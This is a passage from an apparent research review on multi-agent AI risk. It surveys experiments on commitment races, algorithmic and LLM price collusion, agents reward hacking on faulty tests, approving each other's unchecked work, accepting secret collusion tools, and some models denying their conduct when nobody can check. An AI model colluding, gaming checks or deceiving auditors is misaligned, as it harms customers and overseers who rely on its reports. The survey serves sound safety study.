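One proposed remedy makes conflict less destructive without resolving the underlying dispute. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Usually, the agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargaining as though the harm had stayed the same. Suppose the drivers pad their cars, so that each loses 2 in a crash instead of 10. If they adjust their driving to the padding, each goes straight half the time, they crash one time in four, and each loses 0.5 on average, five times as much as without padding. If they keep driving as though they would lose 10 in a crash, each loses only 0.02 on average. The remedy therefore requires a credible promise not to take advantage of the padding, and each side must prefer joining to opting out. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that some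 versions may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an early commitment race could make the remedy unavailable.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried one version on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if the agent refuses, Bob's business suffers no harm. This only works if Alice believes that the agent minds both equally.

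The researchers tested this on 101 scenarios, using older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Just instructing a model to adopt the new goal worked poorly. Results were much better when the model first recognised a threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally answered the translation in a separate prompt that didn't mention burning. Extra training worked about as well, but with more side effects. So a moderately capable model can follow such a policy if people design it. The experiment did not address the harder question of whether two rival agents would agree to adopt one.

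### Can a simple rule join the race?

In a commitment race, agents must be able to commit, others must be able to see that they have committed, and the agents must foresee the advantage of committing early. These conditions require very different abilities.

Making a commitment takes hardly any intelligence. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure a nuclear counterattack even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the system relied heavily on sensors and fixed rules, although officers in a bunker still had a part in the final decision. The machinery did not need to understand American strategy. A fully automatic version would have been a stronger commitment because it would have lacked the intelligence to reconsider.

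An agent does need a way to bind itself. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly things would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. This threat wasn't credible because her parents knew she would have to breathe. A software agent no wiser than she was could bind itself by handing a decision to a program it cannot change.

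Simple agents can also find it easier to make their commitments visible. An outsider can tell what a ten-line rule will do by reading it, which nobody can do with a large neural network. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that making commitments conditional on other agents' commitments requires agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A sophisticated agent might therefore have more trouble than a crude one proving that it won't back down. The ability that matters here is the other side's ability to notice the commitment, believe it and yield. Secret commitments also deter nobody, and the Soviet government did not announce Perimeter to the world.

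Foresight is the most demanding requirement for a commitment race. An agent that hurries to commit for strategic reasons has to predict that others will give way to a commitment already in place. People can make such predictions, so this doesn't take superhuman ability. The agent itself doesn't always need this foresight. A company that notices a rival's purchasing agent yielding to whoever refuses first can tell its own agent to refuse first. Training that rewards good deals could produce the same stubbornness by trial and error, without any agent understanding why it works.

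Commitments can collide even when no agent has the foresight that a race, strictly speaking, requires. Suppose a hotel's booking agent cancels all of a travel firm's reservations if any payment is late, and the travel firm's agent withholds all payments if the hotel cancels anything. One late payment would deadlock them, even though neither program hurried to commit and neither can predict the other.

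Such collisions become more common with scale. If every agent deals with every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. If one pair in a hundred has conflicting rules, the larger group has about 5,000 potential deadlocks, while the smaller group probably has none. Most would be minor, and two managers could settle them by telephone. The stakes depend on what the rules control and whether anyone can cancel them in time. A more capable agent might devise worse threats or stop its owner from withdrawing them. For commitment races, this supports a version of the severity claim but not the necessity claim.

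### Threats and promises between language models

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 examine parts of this process separately. Kundu and colleagues had models play the game of chicken with the payoffs above. Without further information, most models chose to swerve 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. When told that the other player reasoned similarly to them, most swerved more often, and usually every time. Swerving makes sense if an agent expects its counterpart to make the same choice, because going straight would then mean a crash.

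The exception, Gemma 4 31B (one of Google's smaller models), is more worrying. When told that the other player's reasoning was 0% similar to its own, it always went straight. One rationale is that a completely different player will do the opposite and swerve. But the prompt also said that the other player had the same information. If both players followed that rationale, they would crash every time, much like two drivers who each throw away their steering wheel because they expect the other to keep theirs.

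Agents in this experiment could not commit to anything. In other experiments they could make announcements, but these were poor substitutes for commitments. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned public promises to leading models in six one-off games, let them see everyone's promises, and then let them act privately. According to the paper's subtitle, the models easily broke the promises for self-interest.

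In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models record a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of each of six games. When a model deviated from its announcement, it had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of deviations were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in payoff lasted through all ten rounds. In chicken, that mismatch could cause a crash if one agent considers itself bound to go straight and the other takes its announcement for a bluff.

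Announcements can also help. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents exchanged non-binding messages before each round of several games, including Snowdrift, which ranks its outcomes in the same order as chicken. The messages made play more stable. But the worst outcome in Snowdrift paid 0, only one point less than giving way, so nothing in the game was as bad as chicken's crash. Also, neither agent could bind itself or see the other's message before sending its own.

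Most tests of threats and binding promises have had the model receive them rather than make them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts stating that the other party has already committed to an action by signing a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Giving in this way would reward anyone who threatened the model first.

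None of these experiments lets two language-model agents lock in their choices before either sees what the other has done, so the evidence on commitment races is still mostly theoretical. A direct test would let each agent lock in its choice, vary the delay before the other agent finds out, and compare weaker models with stronger ones in the same game.

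## Do agents need to be clever to fix prices?

Price fixing is the best-studied form of collusion between machines. Sellers who compete every day can punish each other tomorrow for cutting prices today, and that threat may be enough to keep prices high without a binding contract or even a message.

### When a high price holds

Suppose several shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $10, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the shops charge $15, any one of them can take every customer by charging $14.99. The others must then match that price or go lower, and the price falls towards $10, where nobody makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

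Repetition can stop the fall, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Suppose each shop charges $15 as long as all the others have done so, and charges $10 forever once anyone undercuts. Let n be the number of shops, which together earn $100 a round at the high price and share it equally. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of a dollar earned in the next round. A shop that goes along with the high price earns

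(100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / [n(1 − δ)].

A shop that undercuts by a cent earns almost the whole $100 once and nothing afterwards. Going along is therefore at least as good if 100 / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ 100, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For two shops, the threshold is 0.50. At that value, going along is worth $50 + $25 + $12.50 and so on, which adds up to $100, the same as cheating. The threshold is 0.67 for three shops and 0.875 for eight, because each of the eight gets only $12.50 a round by going along but can still get about $100 by cheating.

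The formula has no term for intelligence, and a program could follow the shops' rule with a couple of lines of code. But the formula shows only whether a high price would last once the shops were charging it. They still have to arrive at the same high price without discussing it, which Ivaldi and colleagues expect to be harder in larger groups. High profits also attract new sellers, unless something keeps them out.

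### Speed helps and numbers hinder

δ equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate between one round and the next. If interest is 5% a year and shops change their prices once a year, δ is about 0.952, and up to 21 shops can sustain a high price under the formula. If they change prices daily, δ is about 0.9999, and more than 7,000 can. A shop that undercuts the others gains much less if they can respond tomorrow instead of next year. This assumes that they notice the cut at once, so fast pricing helps collusion only if prices are also easy to see.

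The scale view groups together the number, speed and connectivity of agents, but speed and visible prices make collusion easier, while a larger number of sellers makes it harder. When prices change quickly, the main obstacle for 7,000 shops is likely to be settling on a common price without communicating, rather than the temptation to undercut it. Having more agents can still increase the total harm, because the same pricing software could operate in thousands of small markets, each with only two or three sellers.

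### Programs that learned to charge more

The classic experiment used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation. After every action, it updates the relevant estimate based on the result. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of these programs compete as sellers. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so its whole strategy fitted in a table of 3,375 numbers. The programs could not send messages, started with no information about the market, and were not instructed to collude. They still ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over ordinary competition.

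The programs also seemed to punish cheating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. More patient programs colluded more, much as the theory predicts. They obtained over 80% of the extra profit with δ at 0.95, but only 16% with δ at 0.35. Collusion was weaker but still substantial with three or four sellers.

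The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting. That would take more than 2,300 years at one round a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

High prices could also result from bad learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion is usually called genuine if sellers keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other, and spurious if they just haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. It also proves that Q-learning programs can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

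Calvano and colleagues considered whether poor learning alone could explain the high prices. If it could, one would expect programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival for cutting its price, to keep prices high too. Those programs made only modest extra profits. The researchers also calculated how much each program could have gained by improving its strategy. In about half of one set of 1,000 runs, neither program could have done better along the path they ended up following, and the average loss from not using the best strategy was 0.2%.

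In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) make a strong case that this reply is incomplete. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then stopped the learning. A single price cut followed by a return to normal was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the rival responded in much the same way when the researchers forced a price *increase*, which a cartel would have no reason to punish. A seller that planned several moves ahead could have earned 17.5% more on average, so the apparent punishment did not deter the most profitable way of cheating. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, the figure was still 10.4%.

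The programs did not carry a collusive strategy to new partners either. With their original partners, they priced about 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. With partners from other training runs, this fell to 13%. When they faced a scripted seller that would have kept the price high for as long as they did, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. Each pair had apparently fallen into a pricing habit by chance, without either program testing whether breaking it would be more profitable.

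Researchers quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) point out that customers pay the high price whichever explanation is right. The paper also notes that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in real pricing. But the explanation does matter for the dispute about capability. If the programs learned to punish, a very simple learner can acquire a strategy for collusion. If they failed to learn, they raised prices with even less ability, and better learners might lower prices.

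Some evidence supports the last possibility. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven learning methods against each other in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned reached that level within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took 600,000, so their customers could overpay for a long time before prices became competitive. When two copies of UCB were paired, prices were still near the maximum after 10 million rounds.

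### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so they used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from those differences.

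A working-paper summary published by Assad reports that margins rose by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply cut costs or predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. A later version, quoted by Harrington (2024), finds that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all the stations adopted it.

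The study cannot show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or merely reacted to each other in a way that kept prices up. But this software was on sale years before language models could run a shop, and it apparently raised margins in real markets. If so, this harm does not require superhuman ability.

### Language models as sellers

The text used to train language models includes accounts of price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment with GPT-4 in which researchers first checked which models could price well as a monopolist, a minimum requirement for testing them against competitors. Small changes to the instructions then had a large effect on prices. One version emphasised protecting profitability, and another mentioned that a lower price could win more sales.

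In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the conditions one at a time. Their sellers were copies of a 32-billion-parameter (32B) version of DeepSeek-R1. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each seller had a cost of $1, saw up to 100 past rounds, and was told to maximise profit with a given δ. It did not know how demand worked and could not send messages. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

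Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two sellers that cared only about the current round (δ = 0) settled at $1.47, and a pair with one seller of each type settled at $1.62. All the sellers used the same model, so the price differences came from their goals, not their ability.

Prices were also higher when both sellers could see each other's past prices. When only one could, the average fell to about $1.58. In one run, the seller without this information kept its price at $1.60, and the other gave up trying to raise prices and undercut it at $1.55. Bichler and colleagues likewise found that hiding rivals' prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change they tried, although results varied widely between runs.

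Adding sellers had a less straightforward effect. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, but competition between more sellers should produce a lower price. The table uses their demand formula to give the right comparison for each group:

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Price that maximises joint profit | Average price charged | Rounds to settle |
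|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 542 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | never settled |

The $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round. Three sellers did as well as a perfectly organised cartel. Four took much longer and fell well short of a cartel, but still charged 23% more than the competitive price, about the same markup as two sellers. With five sellers, the lowest price was still about 15% above the competitive price. Collusion got harder as the group grew, but larger groups still colluded more than the original comparison suggests.

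The five sellers were patient enough to sustain a high price, but they failed to settle on one. Their discount factor δ was 0.95, and the simple formula requires only 0.80 for five sellers. In their written explanations, the sellers mentioned fear of being undercut and of starting a price war.

The researchers also paired the 32B model with a 14B version. The two still colluded, but took 458 rounds instead of 195. Their average price was $1.78, almost the same as for two 32B models. In the run described in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price early on, while the smaller one experimented before following it. The larger model then charged slightly less than its partner and took more of the sales. The researchers did not pair two 14B models, so the experiment cannot show whether the smaller model could collude without a more capable one to follow.

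Q-learning programs were worse partners for fixing prices. When one of them faced a 32B language model, prices never settled, whether or not the program kept learning. The language model tried to hold a steady price, while the program kept jumping between prices. Compatibility seems to have mattered more than equal capability.

### Cheap models and familiar prices

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested even less capable sellers. Each market had four sellers, all using the cheapest model from a major provider with its reasoning set to the minimum. They could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination or rivals' strategies. Over 20 runs, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers captured an average of 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none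 of it, because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Sellers that share a model may not need to search for a common price. In every run of Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both prices were above the monopoly level of 2.05, so the sellers only had to lower their prices together and then stop. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit by about 70%. As with the Q-learning programs, the high price seems to have lasted partly because few sellers tried undercutting it.

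Mixing the models sometimes prevented price fixing. In markets with one seller of each kind, sellers captured 2% of the extra profit on average. But in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, they captured 92%, more than with either model alone, so mixing models is not a reliable safeguard.

Sellers can also solve the coordination problem by talking. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading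 a public board of listings.

Eight sellers would need a δ of at least 0.875 in the simple formula, but even with a high δ they would still have to work out which price to charge. They did this in the private channel, and they could see on the public board whether anyone had cheated. Anthropic does not name the models or give the number of runs for this game, and it did not compare stronger agents with weaker ones. It attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, an explanation that fits Lee's results.

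### What ability adds

The most obvious benefit of ability is speed. Calvano's programs had to learn by trial and error what language models can learn from a textbook, and they took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, while language models took a few hundred. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language model competed with a very simple program that raised its price after making a sale and lowered it after failing to. From the third round, the model matched the program's price, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. They reached the maximum price by round 21, and only one of them had to work out how to raise prices together.

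Ability can also undermine collusion. When the language model tried to keep prices high against one fast-learning program, the program priced just below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped trying to keep prices high, and they fell. A seller that is good at finding profitable undercuts is a bad partner for a cartel unless it expects retaliation or gives enough weight to later profits to hold back.

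Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, which they describe as more capable than their main model. Two patient copies charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, which left customers worse off than the monopoly price would. By the experiment's demand formula, each seller would earn only about 7% more than under competition, compared with roughly 50% more at the monopoly price. When the researchers told the model to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, barely above cost. A Q-learning program could not have followed this instruction, and a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give it.

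Price fixing therefore provides little evidence that multi-agent risk requires superhuman capability, and mixed evidence that risk rises with capability. Weak agents can keep prices high when they are patient, deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's prices and are few in number. Language can help larger groups agree. However, nobody in these experiments was trying to catch the sellers. A cartel under investigation might need to hide its messages and invent innocent reasons for its prices, which would take more ability than matching a publicly posted price.

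## Do agents need to be clever to deceive people together?

The price-fixing sellers had nobody to hide from. Deception involves someone who might find out, so it should demand more of the agents. How much more depends on what they are doing. Thirty students might each copy an essay from the same website without speaking to each other. Two might agree to swap answers in a test. A group might invent its laboratory results for a whole year and keep its notebooks consistent in case the teacher asks. AI agents could do something similar in each case, with roughly these requirements:

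| | Parallel shortcut | Agreed rule-breaking | Sustained deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents do | Separately take the same dishonest shortcut | Agree to break a rule | Keep up a shared falsehood over time and across tasks |
| Memory | None | Enough to remember the deal | A record of the false story and who has heard it |
| Communication | None, though seeing others' work can help | An offer and a reply | Regular contact, or a very simple story |
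| Predicting others | None | Whether the partner will keep its word | What investigators will ask, and whether a partner will confess |
| Concealment | Enough to pass the check | Little, if nobody is looking | Constant, including under questioning |

### The same shortcut without a plot

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Working alone, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated this way 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat listed there as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

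Agents did not need a proposal from another agent, or even a teammate, to cheat. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The habit mostly stayed within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty), but the figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only their notes. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the problem but never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

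Agents in a group can also split over whether to cheat. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. After about an hour, one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread in 27 minutes. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), 9% of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately and another 5% resisted at first but gave in. Most of the rest never noticed it, but 24% refused to use it, and some of these reported the others, so a plot that depended on everyone's silence would have failed.

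Agents that tell the same lie can look as if they are conspiring when they are not. In one game in *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had five copies of Llama 4 Maverick split a restaurant bill. The copies nearly always said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. All five did better than if they had kept their word.

### Approving work that nobody has checked

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by a different Shi with Zhang and Yang, comes closer to a joint plot. Two agents worked together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent did its own task, such as testing Python code or searching a database, and then judged whether the other had done its task correctly. The agents were supposed to approve each other's work only after receiving the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to the Polish newspaper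 Rzeczpospolita, and each agent could send only five messages of 200 characters. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the experiment and explains why the rule was hard to keep. A verdict earned 10 points if it matched the truth. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, approving it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In these runs p was about 0.87, so approving earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3. The incentive to break the rule grows as agents become more competent, because their work is correct more often. Agents don't need cunning to respond to this incentive, only a tendency to adjust to feedback.

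In 93.6% of sequences across ten models, the two agents eventually approved each other's work without the log, but never in the first round. Typically, an agent rejected its partner's work, learned that the work had been correct, wrote itself a private note loosening the rule, and then approved work without the log. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before their first improper approval.

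The models came to break the rule in different ways. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of attempts, agreeing that both should approve because the log would not fit. GPT-5.6 Luna agents more often followed a partner's lead (62.5%). One agent approved without the log and earned the points, and the other then lowered its standards. Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually (68%) decided separately to ignore the rule, without any stated agreement. Only open negotiation is clearly agreed rule-breaking. Agents that decide separately are taking the same shortcut, which happens to benefit both, so the 94% figure combines behaviours that require quite different abilities.

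It is unclear whether this was deception. An approval implies that a check took place, so anyone relying on it would be misled. In Luo and colleagues' runs with an untrained Qwen3.6-27B, 10.5% of verdicts approved incorrect work. Yet the agents seem to have been looking for a sensible reading of an impossible rule as much as for points. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded approval whether or not the work was correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of mutual approval fell from 72% to zero. An agent seeking only points would have approved more often.

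Ability does not explain the difference between good and bad behaviour here. Luo and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.6-27B in training for having evidence rather than for guessing correctly. Improper mutual approval fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. A trained agent also kept to the rule when its partner was untrained. In a comparison of ten models on ten of the original fifty sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but broke the rule with its partner in 82% of rounds, compared with 14% for Gemma 4 31B.

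### Accepting a secret advantage

Those agents drifted into breaking a rule. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents the means to collude and let them choose whether to use it. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze each other for a few turns.

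Agents were offered either a private message channel or private hints to share with one partner, and were told explicitly that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. They could decline without a penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

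The researchers then described the same tools neutrally, still as private and exclusive but without calling them unfair or presenting them as a weapon against the other players. They later repeated the comparison with four newer models. The table gives the share of offers that each model accepted:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
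| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Many of the refusals therefore depended on how the offer was worded, and anyone recruiting agents for a real plot could choose the neutral version. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, and Qwen2.5-72B still refused the channel, when the offer left out only the statement that the tool was unfair. Explicit ethical warnings made most models less willing, cutting acceptance to 16% or less among the larger of the original twelve. Three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time, so on this measure some of the weakest agents were the most willing to collude.

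The four smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, were also able to collude when they played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with the private channel cut their rate of challenges from 98% to 31%, and their average score tripled. About three-quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. Some larger models had more trouble forming an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but 97% of the time it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude always declined, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance.

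These results are good evidence that small models can make a secret deal and profit from it, but much weaker evidence that they can hide one. The researchers' setup kept the deal secret, since the other players could not see the channel and nobody questioned the partners about it.

### Does it last, and do agents lie about it?

Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a shorter version of the mutual-checking experiment to test whether collusion persists. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had twice approved each other's work without the log, saved their memories, and then changed one thing at a time. After a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs of GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds respectively. Pairs that had never received rewards never did this.

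The behaviour also continued after the partnership ended. When a newcomer replaced one agent and the rewards stopped, the remaining agent still approved unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, although the newcomer never reciprocated. The Q-learning sellers, by contrast, had mostly lost their high prices with new partners. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every pair, so it required a record of past rounds but not a cooperating partner.

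The improper approvals look more like habit than conspiracy. Conspirators would stop or hide once they learned that an auditor had noticed them. Cahyono tried deducting 10 points for each improper approval and sending an audit message that named the violation. GPT-6 Luna pairs mostly stopped, but the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs continued openly in more than 80% of rounds. When Cahyono instead gave agents complete logs, they read them and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, so they did not appear to be protecting bad work once they could check it.

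In a small follow-up with GPT-6 Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". The agents had approved work in 50 of 60 verdicts without the log, and none of them lied to the auditor. This is the most direct evidence against a shared deception. However, none of the GPT-6 Luna pairs in the main experiment had made an explicit agreement, so these agents probably had no promise to keep. A pair that had openly negotiated, as Gemini's did, might answer differently.

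Agents sometimes lie about their own conduct. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. The models almost always told the truth when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were fair to everyone, so it was not lying specifically to protect an alliance. Still, lying only when nobody can check is one of the skills a lasting plot would require.

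Evidence of deception over longer periods mostly concerns agents acting alone. *LH-DECEPTION*, which had one agent work under another's supervision, reports "chains of deception" that short tests miss. In the restaurant game, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 broke its word at least 90% of the time in each of the ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time in the first round, but 6% of the time in the second and less than 30% in later rounds. The evidence linking ability to hidden messages is thin. According to the Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the startup Emergence reports that the models it considers most advanced wrote the most opaque messages in its simulation.

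### Opportunism or conspiracy?

Supporters of the scale view emphasise that ordinary models broke the rules for ordinary rewards. If a company used pairs of agents to check each other's work 10,000 times a day, and 10.5% of their verdicts approved incorrect work, about 1,050 errors a day would get through without any agent needing a plan. Agents have also broken rules outside designed tests. In June 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and pooled answers on an obscure German wiki to cheat at a web-search task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also communicated without permission.

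Supporters of the capability view can reply that none of these cases was a lasting conspiracy. The checking agents faced a rule they could not satisfy, and they went back to proper checking as soon as they could. The card players were given their method of secrecy. The wiki was public, and activity on it fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. A group that wanted to deceive its supervisors for months would have to give consistent answers under questioning and deal with honest colleagues like the 24% in DeepMind's experiment.

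The scale view is more convincing on parallel shortcuts and simple agreements, but the evidence on sustained deception does not yet favour either side. The agents that told the auditor the truth may have been unwilling to lie rather than unable, and training can change how willing agents are to lie without changing how well they can do it.

A better test would start with pairs of agents that had agreed to break a rule and been told to hide it. An investigator would question the two agents separately over several days and tasks, compare their answers, and offer each a reward for confessing. The experimenters would repeat this with weaker and stronger models while keeping memory, messages and rewards the same. They would also judge the agents by their actions, since *Colosseum* (2026) warns that agents may discuss collusion without carrying it out. If weak pairs could keep up the deception,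 the capability view would lose its strongest support in this area. If only stronger pairs could, ability would matter, but the level needed might still be well below that of a good human liar.

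## Can numbers, speed and connections cause harm without strategy?

Many failures require no planning, though fooling an investigator does. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute found that feedback between agents can disrupt a whole system even when each agent stays within its limits, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. The number of agents, their connections, their similarity and their speed can each cause such disruption in a different way, as simple arithmetic shows.

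### Rare accidents among many pairs

Accidents, like clashing commitments, multiply in large groups because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance each day of a harmful interaction, such as two programs overwriting each other's files. Ten agents would have an accident about once in 61 years, a thousand would have one about every two days, and ten thousand would have about 50 a day, even though the individual agents are no worse.

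A company that tested ten of these agents together for a year would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The calculation assumes that every agent deals with every other. If each deals with only ten others, a thousand agents form 5,000 pairs and have an accident about every 200 days. The number of accidents then grows in proportion to the number of agents, not to its square. Frequent accidents also need not be serious, and a small accident has to spread to become a large one.

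### How far one error travels

Let R be the average number of other agents to which each faulty agent passes its error. One faulty agent affects R others, those affect R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

Let R be the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes an error. One error then reaches an average of 5 agents when R is 0.8, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, the error can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents, though it may die out early by chance. If R is 1.5 and the number of agents that each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of errors die out early.

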